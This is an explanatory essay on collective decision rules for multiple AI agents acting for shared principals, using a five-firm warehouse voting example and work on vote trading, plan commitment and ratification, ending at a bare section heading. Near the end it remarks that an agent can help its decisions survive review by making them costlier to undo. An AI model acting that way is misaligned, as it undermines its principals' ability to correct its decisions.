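# Safeguards for sequences of decisions by multiple AI agents: ratification, reversibility, expiry, supermajorities and commitment to whole plans

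## How a series of approved decisions can leave every principal worse off

An AI agent is a program that makes decisions or carries out tasks on someone's behalf, today usually with a large language model choosing what to do next. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. When several principals share something, such as a budget, a warehouse or a codebase, their agents have to settle questions together. The simplest way is step-by-step voting, in which the agents vote on each question as it comes up and never on the sequence as a whole.

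Human committees often work this way too, and economists have known since at least the 1950s that even when every decision follows the rules, the accumulated result can be one that no principal wants. The usual proposals for preventing this involve changing the decision rules. Principals can agree on a whole plan in advance, vote on the accumulated result, let decisions expire, require more votes for steps that nobody can undo, or keep decisions reversible. Each adds some stability but causes delay, deadlock, lost opportunities or hours of review.

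### Five principals and five motions

Suppose five firms share a warehouse, and each has an agent that votes on how to run it. The agents vote on five motions, one after another. Each motion gives three firms 2 points each and takes 4 points from each of the other two, where a point is whatever unit the firms use to measure gains and losses, such as money. Motion 1 benefits firms 1, 2 and 3. The next four motions benefit firms 2-3-4, 3-4-5, 4-5-1 and 5-1-2, in that order. Every agent faithfully votes yes if a motion benefits its firm and no if it does not, so all five motions pass by three votes to two.

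| After | Votes in favour | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 | Principal 4 | Principal 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motion 1 | 1, 2, 3 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| Motion 2 | 2, 3, 4 | −2 | +4 | +4 | −2 | −8 | −4 |
| Motion 3 | 3, 4, 5 | −6 | 0 | +6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Motion 4 | 4, 5, 1 | −4 | −4 | +2 | +2 | −4 | −8 |
| Motion 5 | 5, 1, 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −10 |

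Each principal won three votes and lost two, gaining 6 points and losing 8, for a net loss of 2. Each is worse off by its own measure, so we can tell the outcome is bad without comparing one principal's points with another's.

This happens because a majority vote depends on how many principals gain, regardless of how much anyone gains or loses. The motions would pass even if each loser lost 400 points. Each motion creates 6 points and destroys 8, and the rotation spreads the net loss evenly. More generally, if every motion gives *g* to three principals and takes *l* from the other two, everyone ends at 3*g* − 2*l* over a full rotation, which is below zero whenever *l* is more than one and a half times *g*.

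This outcome is also hard to predict from the running totals. Principal 3 is 6 points up after motion 3 and has good reason to be pleased with its agent. Principals 3 and 4 are still ahead after motion 4, and all five principals are below zero only after the last vote. Agents 5, 1 and 2 are still right to support the last motion, because it raises their principals' totals from −4 to −2.

### Why more faithful agents would not help

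Much of the worry about AI agents concerns agents that do not do what their principals want. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, describe the result as agency loss, a gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system actually does. They trace it to two conditions: agents know things that the principal cannot see, and agents have goals that differ from the principal's. Neither condition holds in the warehouse. Each firm could read every line of its agent's reasoning, find nothing to object to, and still end at −2. (A trajectory is the whole sequence of decisions together with the state it has produced, and it can be unacceptable even when every step complies with its constraints, as Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, argues.)

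Looking further ahead does not help the agents as long as each acts alone. Suppose all of them know the full list of motions from the start. When motion 5 arrives, the earlier results are fixed, and three agents still do better by passing it. Motion 5 will therefore pass whatever happens to motion 4, so agents should judge motion 4 on its own merits, and the same reasoning runs back to motion 1. This is an instance of a general result about separable preferences, where a voter's view of one bill does not depend on what happens to the others. For separable preferences and simple yes-or-no bills, Miller, in *Logrolling, Vote Trading, and the Paradox of Voting* (1977), reports a proof by John Ferejohn that the best individual strategy is to vote one's honest preference on each bill.

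Restraint by a single agent makes matters worse for its own principal. If agent 1 votes against motion 1 out of prudence, the motion fails, the other four pass, and principal 1 ends at −4 instead of −2. An agent that cared equally about all five firms would oppose every motion, since each causes a net loss of 2 points. Five such agents would keep every firm at zero. But if only agent 1 behaves this way, it defeats the three motions that would have benefited its own principal, motions 2 and 3 still pass, and principal 1 ends at −8. No firm has a reason to send such an agent unless the others do too.

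### Tullock's roads, Kahn's railway and traded votes

The idea that individually sensible votes can together produce a bad result goes back at least to the economist Gordon Tullock. Charles Rowley recalls in his introduction to Tullock's *Virginia Political Economy* (2004) that most economists and nearly all political scientists strongly supported majority voting in 1959. That year, in *Problems of Majority Voting*, Tullock (1959) questioned it as a way to allocate resources. He and James Buchanan then reworked the article as *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962).

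The chapter describes an imaginary township of a hundred farmers. Four or five of them depend on each stretch of local road, any farmer may propose a repair, and all hundred share the cost through a tax. Voted on alone, every proposal would fail, because about 95 farmers would be paying for a road they do not need. So the farmers bargain. Each promises to vote for other people's repairs until he has the 51 votes he needs for his own, and he counts as a cost only the repairs he has promised to support. The other 49 farmers help pay for his repair and get nothing in return. But he also helps pay for repairs under bargains that his neighbours make without him. The township ends up maintaining every road to a higher standard, and at greater expense, than makes sense even for the farmers who live along it.

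A farmer who refuses to trade votes, and judges every road by the standard he thinks right for all of them, pays for everyone else's repairs and never gets his own road repaired. He is in the same position as the public-spirited agent 1. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a farmer may never gain by holding back under the existing rules, but may well gain by supporting a rule change that binds everyone. They also noted that if a minority of farmers cares intensely about good roads everywhere, the heavy spending might be better than what the median voter would choose.

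The farmers have to trade votes to get anything passed, whereas each warehouse motion already has a majority. In 1966 Alfred Kahn, a Cornell economist, described a case with neither trades nor votes, which he called the "tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells it. A passenger railway was the only reliable way into Ithaca, New York, in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could. In May 1959 the railway, short of revenue, shut the line, to the travellers' dismay. They had chosen how to travel one trip at a time, assuming the trains would keep running, but the railway had to decide whether to run the line at all. Kahn observed that if a hundred customers each choose *x*, they may together bring about 100*x*, even though they might have voted against 100*x* if asked. He suggested testing this by asking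 residents how much they would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the service. *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) applies the argument to losses of farmland and the mismanagement of the Florida Everglades.

Voters who meet to bargain, unlike Kahn's travellers, can sometimes repair the damage by trading votes. In the warehouse, if agent 1 promises to oppose motion 1 in exchange for agent 4 opposing motion 3, both motions fail. Principals 1 and 4 each give up a gain of 2 and avoid a loss of 4. After the other three motions pass, principals 1, 2, 4 and 5 finish at zero, but principal 3, who took no part in the deal, finishes at −6.

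Riker and Brams (1973) study this kind of harm to bystanders in *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. They showed formally that a trade helps the traders but may harm everyone else. They judged that occasional trading is probably good for the group. Systematic trading, however, can produce a paradox in which every trade helps those who make it, yet everybody is worse off when everybody trades. The freedom to make deals is therefore not a reliable cure. Although one trade helps four of the five firms in the warehouse example, trading causes the waste in the township example.

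### The status quo, the baseline and majority cycles

The status quo is whatever stays in force if a motion fails. In the warehouse, it changes each time a motion passes. The first vote is between motion 1 and the original arrangement, the second is between motion 2 and the arrangement that motion 1 produced, and so on. Theorists call the status quo endogenous when today's decision stays in force tomorrow unless another decision replaces it. None of the five votes compares the final arrangement with the original, which would win five to nothing.

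The baseline is the state with which principals compare an accumulated result, and the choice of baseline can determine whether that result counts as a loss or a gain. For example, principal 5 ends 2 points below its starting position but 6 points above its position after motion 2, which was −8.

The six rows of the table form a Condorcet cycle, a set of options in which each loses to another in a majority vote, so none wins. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives the classic case of three voters and three options. One voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. In the warehouse, each new state beats the one before it by three votes to two, and the starting point beats the final state unanimously.

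Each of the 32 possible combinations of passed and rejected motions loses to another combination. Any combination that leaves a motion out loses to the same combination with that motion added, and the combination of all five loses to having none. Miller proved more generally that, when preferences are separable, the combination made up of the majority's choice on every motion always belongs to the top cycle, the smallest set of outcomes that majorities prefer to everything outside it. Belonging to the top cycle guarantees little, because in the warehouse example passing all five motions belongs to it and is worse for every principal than doing nothing.

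Scholars disagreed in the 1970s about how vote trading relates to cycles. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, claimed that the preferences that make trading possible are the same ones that produce majority cycles. Miller thought this claim conflated two cases. He found that cycles are closely connected to logrolling, his term for a majority coalition combining to impose a different result, but not to a smaller group merely coordinating its votes, as agents 1 and 4 do above.

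Voting on the pieces separately can also cause milder problems. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker pointed out that Americans vote separately for president, senator and representative, and that the winning combination of parties may be one that no voter chose. Similarly, each firm in the warehouse example would most like to pass only the three motions that benefit it, and no firm would pick all five. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) describes Anscombe's paradox, in which a majority of voters may prefer to reverse every decision that issue-by-issue voting produced. If agents 1, 2 and 3 each favour a different one of three proposals, and agents 4 and 5 favour all three, every proposal passes three to two, but agents 1, 2 and 3, who form a majority, each lose two votes out of three.

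At least three of the five agents are on the winning side of every vote, so the average principal wins at least three motions in five. All five principals can therefore end up worse off only if the average loss is larger than the average gain. Anscombe's paradox, by contrast, can arise even when every issue matters equally.

Grandi's work helps to explain why checking decisions two at a time would miss some of these failures. Suppose the warehouse budget covers at most three motions. Each agent votes for exactly three, but five pass. Grandi defines a paradox as a case like this, in which every voter's choices satisfy a condition but the collective result breaks it. He proves that majority voting avoids such paradoxes only for conditions that reduce to requirements on at most two decisions each. A rule such as "never both A and B" is safe because any two majorities share at least one voter,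 so if A and B both passed, somebody must have voted for both. This guarantee does not extend to limits that bind three or more decisions together, such as the warehouse budget.

### Five safeguards

Under plan commitment, the agents make a binding choice at the start about what they will do at every later step, in every circumstance. The five firms would decide whether each motion passes before the first one came to a vote.

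Ratification is a vote by the principals, rather than their agents, to keep or reject the accumulated result after comparing it with a baseline. For example, the firms might let the agents finish and then compare the warehouse with how it was before motion 1.

A sunset clause ends a decision on a set date unless the voters pass it again. Expiry as a block ends all the decisions made in a period together unless one vote renews them all.

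A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as four votes out of five. The proposal is to require one for irreversible decisions, meaning those whose effects are impossible or impractical to undo. Theorists have studied higher thresholds in a model with a "pit of losses", in which a group votes on random proposals one at a time and becomes poorer through the ones it approves.

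Reversibility means choosing and carrying out decisions so that the principals can undo them later. Rescheduling a train, for example, is much easier to reverse than tearing up the track.

Evidence on these rules comes partly from formal theory, which works out what each rule does under stated assumptions about the voters. It also comes from laboratory experiments in which committees of people, and more recently groups of language-model agents, vote repeatedly. Other evidence comes from legislatures, which have long used sunset clauses and supermajorities, and from some newer organisations whose voting code carries out the result automatically. Data from deployed AI agents cover narrower questions, mainly which actions an agent can undo and how often human reviewers approve its proposals.

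Most of this evidence comes from studies of people, and how much of it applies to AI agents is uncertain. A legislator usually has time between votes to see how the last bargain turned out. An agent may vote many times in an hour, may keep no memory of the previous vote, and may run on the same model as the agents voting against it.

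## Theory: agreeing on the whole plan in advance

No agent in the warehouse gains by holding back alone, but committing to a plan would bind all five at once. If the firms signed a binding plan to pass nothing, each would finish at 0 instead of −2, and they would need one meeting instead of five votes.

Commitment could also help groups adopt useful decisions that they now reject. A voter may like a modest first step but oppose it because it would let others pass a second step that the voter dislikes. If the group made a binding promise to stop after the first step, that voter should support it. Constitutions and long-term contracts rely partly on this reasoning.

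In *Collective Commitment*, Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2018) found that committing to a plan adds nothing if the group's members have the same voting power when choosing between plans as when making the individual decisions. Any plan the group can agree on then leads to the same result as voting step by step, so the group cannot settle on a better one.

### A reform that might be expanded

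The three economists illustrate the difficulty in their 2016 working paper with a legislature of three equal groups, A, B and C. The legislature can keep the status quo, worth 0 to everyone, or pass a moderate reform. If it passes the reform, it learns with probability *q* that expanding it into a radical reform is feasible, and then votes on whether to do so. The moderate reform is worth 1 to A, 2 to B and −2 to C. The radical reform is worth −2 to A, 3 to B and 1 to C. *The Roman Metro Problem* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, uses the same payoffs for a new metro line in Rome, which the city may abandon if the diggers find ancient ruins worth preserving.

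Groups B and C prefer the radical reform to the moderate one, so they will expand the reform if they can. Group A foresees this and expects −2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 3*q* from passing the reform, which is negative when *q* is above 1/3. Group C expects *q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 2, which is negative when *q* is below 2/3. Group B gains either way. When *q* is between 1/3 and 2/3, A and C vote the reform down, even though A and B would both gain from the moderate version.

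A promise never to expand looks like the obvious solution, but it is only one of three plans on offer. With *q* at 1/2, the groups expect these payoffs:

| Plan | A | B | C | Loses to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | Reform and never expand (A and B prefer it) |
| Reform and never expand | 1 | 2 | −2 | Reform and expand if feasible (B and C prefer it) |
| Reform and expand if feasible | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Keep the status quo (A and C prefer it) |

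Group A can offer B a deal never to expand. Group C can then offer B a better deal, which allows expansion. But A and C both prefer no reform to this second deal, so the bargaining returns to where it began. The same cycle appears at every value of *q* between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range, the reform passes without any commitment, and no other plan beats the result.

The outcome can even be worse for everyone than an available alternative. Suppose that after passing the reform, the legislature could also choose a compromise worth half a point to each group, which all three prefer to the status quo. But at the second vote, a majority would always choose the moderate or the radical reform over the compromise, so A and C still block the first step.

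### The theorem and the warehouse

The general model has an odd number of voters and *T* periods. In each period the voters choose between two actions by simple majority. Their choice and chance together determine the next state, which records everything relevant that has happened so far. Each voter's payoff depends on the final state, and no voter is ever indifferent between the two actions. A plan specifies an action for every state the group might reach.

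Under step-by-step voting, each voter supports the action with the higher expected payoff, given how the group will vote later. Working backwards from the last period gives exactly one result, which the economists call *Z*. It is the plan that the group ends up following, although nobody chose it as a whole. One plan beats another if a majority expects more from it at the start. Their Theorem 1 has two parts:

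- If some plan *Y* beats *Z*, then *Y* and *Z* both belong to a Condorcet cycle.
- If some plan beats all the others, it leads to the same outcomes as *Z*.

The proof starts with any plan *Y* that differs from *Z* and finds the last period in which they differ. The plans are identical after that period, so voters choosing an action in that period compare the same futures as voters comparing the plans. A majority prefers *Z*'s action there, which is why that action is part of *Z*. Changing *Y* to match *Z* in that period therefore produces a plan that beats *Y*. Repeating the change for each earlier difference, working back towards the first period, gives a chain in which each plan beats the one before it and the last plan is *Z*. If *Y* also beats *Z*, the chain forms a cycle.

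In the warehouse, *Z* is the plan to pass all five motions. The running totals already formed the cycle, which goes from "nothing" to "motion 1", then to "motions 1 and 2", and so on up to "all five" and back to "nothing". (The proof would add motion 5 first, but the order doesn't matter here because no motion changes the value of another.) Even if all the firms could see that passing nothing is better than passing everything, a majority would still vote to replace "nothing" with "motion 1".

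A real meeting has to end, so whoever arranges the votes gains power. Suppose agent 3 sets the agenda, the other agents vote honestly on each pair of plans, and the winner of each vote faces the next plan. Agent 3 first puts "all five" against "nothing", and "nothing" wins. It then proposes "motion 1", "motions 1 and 2" and "motions 1, 2 and 3" in turn. Each beats the previous winner by three to two, and agent 3 then closes the meeting. Principal 3 finishes at +6, while principals 1 and 5 finish at −6.

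Majority voting on plans could still reduce the total loss, because the firms together lose less than 10 points under any plan other than "all five". But the loss may be spread much less evenly. If the winning plan were motions 2 and 3, principal 1 would finish at −8, compared with −2 under step-by-step voting.

### A different voting rule for plans

Roessler and colleagues extend the theorem beyond simple majorities to supermajorities, vetoes and voting weights that change over time, as long as a condition they call power consistency holds. Power consistency means that if two plans differ only in what the group does in one period, any coalition able to impose its choice in that period can also impose the matching plan at the start. They also prove that the condition is necessary. Whenever it fails, there are some payoffs, though not necessarily all, for which one plan beats both *Z* and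 every other plan.

It does help the five firms. Suppose each motion still needs three votes, but a binding plan needs all five, and the firms go back to step-by-step voting if they cannot agree on a plan. All five prefer "nothing", which gives each firm 0, to step-by-step voting, which gives each −2. Once they have adopted "nothing", no other plan can replace it, because every other plan has a negative total and so leaves at least one firm below zero, and that firm will refuse. "Nothing" is also the only one of the 32 plans that every firm strictly prefers to the step-by-step result.

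Unanimity works here because step-by-step voting hurts everyone. If the list had ended after motion 4, principals 3 and 4 would have been 2 points ahead, and their agents would have vetoed the plan "nothing" even though the other three principals were each at −4. A unanimity rule for plans can thus protect a group from results that are bad for all its members, but not from results that are bad for only most of them.

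Breaking power consistency also takes decisions away from people who would otherwise have made them. Roessler and colleagues give several reasons to require it. A group may want experts to decide technical questions, or local residents local ones, whether the question comes up on its own or as part of a plan. If a step normally needs unanimity, power consistency prevents a bare majority from settling it early by writing it into a plan.

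The five firms all consent to give up their later votes, so this objection has little force in their case. It is stronger when the plan binds principals who join later. Roessler and colleagues expect future decision-makers who had no part in choosing a plan to try to get out of it.

### Plans that treat similar members alike

A group can also keep its majority rule and limit the plans on offer. Roessler and colleagues illustrate this with a trade reform adapted from the economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik. A country has three equal-sized groups. Reform costs each group a one-off amount, and afterwards one group, chosen at random, gains in every period while the other two lose.

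Suppose the reform has a one-off cost of 5 to each group, the winner gains 15 per period and each loser loses 3 per period. Over two periods, the reform is worth 25 to the winner and −11 to each loser, so its expected value to every group beforehand is 1. But once the winner is known, the two losing groups will cancel the reform after one period. A one-period reform has an expected value of −2 to each group, so no group votes to begin it.

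All three groups would gain by committing to two periods of reform. Other plans can beat that commitment, however, by singling out particular groups:

| Plan | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reform for two periods | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancel after one period if group 1 wins | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cancel after one period if group 1 or 2 wins | −3 | −3 | 3 |

Groups 2 and 3 prefer the plan that cancels a win for group 1 to the full reform. Groups 1 and 3 then prefer to cancel a win for group 2 as well. Groups 1 and 2 would rather have no reform than that, and everyone prefers the full reform to none. This cycle disappears if the whole group considers only plans that give similar members the same chances, which rules out the last two rows. The full reform then beats everything left, including a one-period reform and a delayed one.

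The same restriction would help the warehouse. Only two of the 32 plans, "nothing" and "all five", leave all five firms equally well off, and every firm prefers "nothing". However, Roessler and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, under which two members count as similar only if swapping them would leave the game unchanged for everyone. Firms 1 and 2 don't meet it, because swapping them would change which firms benefit together from motion 2. The firms would therefore have to adopt equal treatment as a principle of fairness, and a coalition of three that stood to gain from an unequal plan might object.

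Members could also judge each plan as if they were equally likely to occupy any position in the group. Every firm would then value a plan at the average of the five results, which is −0.4 points for each motion passed, and all would choose "nothing". This is difficult in practice because firms know which position they occupy.

### Principals who differ in patience

A group can change its mind about a plan even when none of its members does. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who choose whatever maximizes the sum of their satisfactions. Constantine values satisfaction tomorrow half as much as satisfaction today, and Patience values it 0.8 times as much. If they are offered 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10 units today.

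If both offers are delayed by a day, the first is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the second 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the couple plans to wait for the 15 units. When the day arrives, they face the original comparison again and take the 10.

In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is general. If members differ at all in patience, every efficient way of combining their preferences is either dictatorial or inconsistent over time. Non-dictatorial voting over such streams of benefits produces cycles. In their laboratory experiments, subjects chose for other people who differed in patience. Three quarters of the subjects favoured the present in the same way as the couple, and fewer than 2% were consistent.

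A group like this needs a binding plan, because otherwise it will drop the one it made. If the group has to reaffirm the plan later, it will vote to drop it.

Millner and Heal (2018) object that this definition of consistency is too restrictive. A group that ranks two rewards differently depending on how far away they are can still carry out its plan if the weight given to each member changes over time. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, uses a model of shared saving and consumption to derive how these weights must change. Each member's weight in the next period must be proportional to their current weight multiplied by their discount factor, which is the share of its value that a benefit keeps when it arrives one period later.

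Patience's weight relative to Constantine's therefore grows by a factor of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 each day. The couple will now wait for the 15 units as planned. After ten days, however, Patience's weight is about 110 times Constantine's, and Constantine would gain by demanding that the weights be reset to equal.

### Principals who differ in beliefs

Weights also shift when principals disagree about facts. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build one machine to act for both of them. He looks for plans that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other plan would give one party more without giving the other less, with each party judging by its own beliefs. He proves that under such a plan the machine must always choose the action that maximises

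*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂.

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights the parties start with. *P*₁ is the probability that party 1's beliefs assign to everything the machine has observed so far, given the machine's own actions, and *E*₁ is what party 1 expects to gain from the action. *P*₂ and *E*₂ are the same quantities for party 2. If the parties share the same beliefs, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are always equal and the parties' relative weights stay fixed. If their beliefs differ, weight shifts towards whichever party predicted the observations better.

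Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. But if they agree that Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The plan is in effect a bet on the cake's color, and a machine that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences cannot carry it out.

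Suppose the cake is red and both must reaffirm the plan before the robot cuts it. Bob gets nothing under the plan and 20 from a split, so he refuses, even though the robot is following the plan he agreed to. Alice would likewise refuse if the cake were green. Because both can foresee this, neither can rely on the bet, and they are left with the even split. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) acknowledges the problem, noting that settling implicit bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the principals still uphold the contract afterwards. It leaves the case where principals keep some control over the machine to future work.

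Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) developed the approach further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. They also built a simple agent of this kind and examined its behaviour in a simple environment.

Giving up the bet may matter less than the gap between 27 and 20 suggests, because Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the cake. One will get 30 and the other will get 0. A rule that lets either back out would protect the loser from a result worth 20 points less than a split. Critch's theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He notes that they may have reason to misreport their beliefs, and that a plan that ignores one party completely can also be Pareto optimal. The parties would therefore still have to negotiate the starting weights.

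### Too many plans, and facts that change

Even principals who agree on everything else would struggle to compare all the possible plans. With *T* yes-or-no steps and no uncertainty, there are 2 to the power *T* plans, so five steps give 32 plans and twenty give more than a million. Voting step by step takes only *T* votes.

Uncertainty makes the number of plans grow much faster, because a complete plan needs an answer for every circumstance. Suppose the firms learn one new yes-or-no fact before each of five votes. They could then face 2 possible situations at the first vote, 4 at the second, and so on up to 32 at the fifth, or 62 in all. That makes 2 to the power 62 complete plans, more than four billion billion. Agents can search through these plans faster than people can, but the principals still have to understand the plan they are binding themselves to.

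In practice, principals would write a shorter plan that leaves out most circumstances. They could also commit to less, for example by fixing a total budget before voting on its parts, which experimenters have tried with human committees. Either way, a plan that omits a circumstance can force the group into a bad decision when that circumstance arises.

Suppose the five firms have bound themselves to pass nothing, and then a change in the market raises the value of motion 4 from 2 points to 10 for each of firms 4, 5 and 1. Passing it would now give those three firms 30 points in total and cost firms 2 and 3 a total of 8. If changing the plan requires unanimity, firms 2 and 3 can block the motion or demand a large share of the gain. But if three votes are enough to change the plan, firms 1, 2 and 3 could have used the same rule to bring back motion 1 on the first day.

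## Theory: voting on the accumulated result

A group has to foresee every circumstance to write a complete plan. Ratification needs less foresight because the principals vote after they know the result. If the five warehouse firms voted after motion 5, with the original arrangement as the baseline, each would compare −2 with 0 and vote to reject the result.

Majority cycles made it hard to choose among the 32 plans. A ratification vote avoids these cycles by offering only two options and then ending the process. A majority of firms would still prefer motion 1 alone to nothing, but nobody can propose it after the final vote.

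### What a final vote guarantees

Horan (2021), in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, analyses legislators who look ahead when they vote. Like group A in the reform example, they may reject a step they like because of what would follow. Nothing follows the last vote, so each legislator does best by voting for whichever of the two remaining options she prefers. In one of Horan's examples, the US Congress first settles two competing amendments to a bill and then votes on whether the resulting bill should replace existing law. Whatever deals came before, the bill passes only if a majority prefers it to existing law.

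If ratifying the result takes three votes out of five, at least three principals must prefer it to the baseline, so a result that hurts everyone cannot pass. If it takes all five, nobody can end up below the baseline. But a majority vote puts no limit on how much the other two principals lose, and no threshold ensures the result is the best one available.

This guarantee depends on the baseline being one of the two options in the last vote. An example in Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, shows what can happen otherwise. A chair proposes policies to three voters, and each proposal that passes becomes the new status quo. Policy *z* is in force at the start. The chair likes *w* best, then *x*, *y* and *z*. The voters rank the policies as follows:

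| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

The chair proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*. The voters can work out that passing *y* eventually leads to *w*, and that rejecting it leads to *x*. Voters 1 and 3 prefer *w* to *x*, so they pass *y*, and the later proposals pass too. The chair gets her favourite policy, *w*, although all three voters prefer the original *z*.

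The chair succeeds because she can adapt each proposal to the last vote. In *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, Shepsle and Weingast (1981) concluded that the way a group builds its agenda limits what a majority can bring about. According to Ali and colleagues' summary of the version published in 1984, a chair facing voters who look ahead can reach only policies that the initial status quo does not "cover". One policy covers a second if it beats the second in a majority vote and every policy that beats the first also beats the second. Here *z* covers *w*, because *z* beats *w* and so does *y*, the only policy that beats *z*, but *z* does not cover *x*. A chair who has to announce her proposals in advance can therefore get *x* but not *w*, even though a majority prefers *z* to *x*.

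A final vote between the accumulated result and *z* would restrict the chair further. Only *y* beats *z*, so the best she could get is *y*, her third choice. Voter 1 would still end up with the policy it likes least.

A deadline alone does not provide this protection. Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds before the deadline, the chair always gets her favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. Leaving the discussion open limits the chair's power, but the coalition that passes an amendment can end up with a policy that all its members like less than the one they started with. *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) shows this for a committee that keeps amending the status quo until nobody can or will change it further, and never takes a final vote.

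### How much a proposer can take

A result that passes may be only slightly better than the baseline. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. Voters can only accept or reject the official's proposal. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official does not control.

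Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $100 per household and considers overspending as bad as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $80, this voter will accept anything up to $120. The limit rises to $160 if the fallback is $40, and to $200 if it is zero. The official asks for an amount close to the limit, leaving the deciding voter barely better off than under the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal apply this to a highway department that wants to replace a bridge, which requires demolishing the old one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests the best size for the new bridge does not depend on the condition of the old one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can persuade voters to spend. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a budget that every one of them would prefer to cut.

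Evidence from Oregon supports the model. Before 1987, when voters there rejected a school budget, the district often had a very low fallback budget or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's dollar spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that this "safety net" made officials much less able to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. However, the model assumes a single proposer who knows how everyone will vote, and Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

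In the warehouse, agent 3 could bring its principal to +6 by controlling the order in which the firms voted on plans. Ratification against the original arrangement would prevent this. Of all the packages that agent 3 could submit, only those with exactly one motion would win three votes, so principal 3 could get at most +2.

Side payments would give agent 3 more options. If points are money, it could propose motion 1 together with a payment of 1.9 points from each of firms 1 and 2 to firm 3. Firms 1 and 2 would each end at +0.1, firm 3 at +5.8, and firms 4 and 5 at −4 each. The package would still pass by three votes to two.

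### Timing, baseline and the cost of undoing

The outcome of a ratification vote also depends on when the principals hold it, what they compare the result with, and how much it costs to undo the result. The table gives the votes for and against keeping the accumulated result if each firm votes according to its own total.

| Vote after | Compared with the original arrangement | Compared with the previous step | Compared with the original, if undoing costs each firm 3 points |
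|---|---|---|---|
| Motion 1 | 3–2, keep | 3–2, keep | 3–2, keep |
| Motion 2 | 2–3, reject | 3–2, keep | 4–1, keep |
| Motion 3 | 1–2 with two indifferent, reject | 3–2, keep | 3–2, keep |
| Motion 4 | 2–3, reject | 3–2, keep | 2–3, reject |
| Motion 5 | 0–5, reject | 3–2, keep | 5–0, keep |

A review after motion 1 is too early to reveal the problem, because three firms are still ahead. By motion 2, three firms are behind.

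More frequent reviews can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the principals vote after every motion, and each rejection restores the original arrangement. They keep motion 1, reject motions 1 and 2 together, keep motion 3, reject motions 3 and 4 together, and keep motion 5. Firms 3 and 4 finish at −4. A single vote after motion 5 would have returned everyone to zero.

That assumes the agents ignore the coming review. If they know that the principals will vote after motion 5, they will let exactly one motion through. Once a motion has passed, the three agents whose firms gain from it will oppose any other, because the principals would reject the larger package and those firms would lose their gain. If the first four motions all fail, the fifth passes. With only one motion passed, the firms' combined loss is 2 points instead of 10, but two firms finish at −4 instead of the −2 they would have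 had without ratification.

If the principals compare each result with the previous step, they approve everything, because they repeat the vote that the agents have just taken. The same happens if they review every motion against the original arrangement but treat each result they keep as the new baseline. To catch gradual losses, they have to hold the baseline fixed across reviews.

However, a fixed baseline can be misleading when circumstances change. Suppose the agents' decisions are worth 2 points to every firm, but a rent increase leaves every firm 3 points worse off over the same period. Each firm is then 1 point below where it started and might reject decisions that helped it. It should compare its result with the −3 it would have had without those decisions. Somebody has to estimate that figure, and whoever does can influence the vote.

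If each firm loses 3 points when the decisions are undone, then after motion 5 each must choose between −2 for keeping the result and −3 for undoing it. All five vote to keep it, even though they all regret it. Any loss above 2 points has this effect. As in the bridge example, voters accept more outcomes when the fallback is worse, so an agent can help its decisions survive by making them more damaging to undo. The firms can avoid this by ratifying the decisions before anyone carries them out, but this also delays the benefits of good decisions.

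### Compositional policy violations

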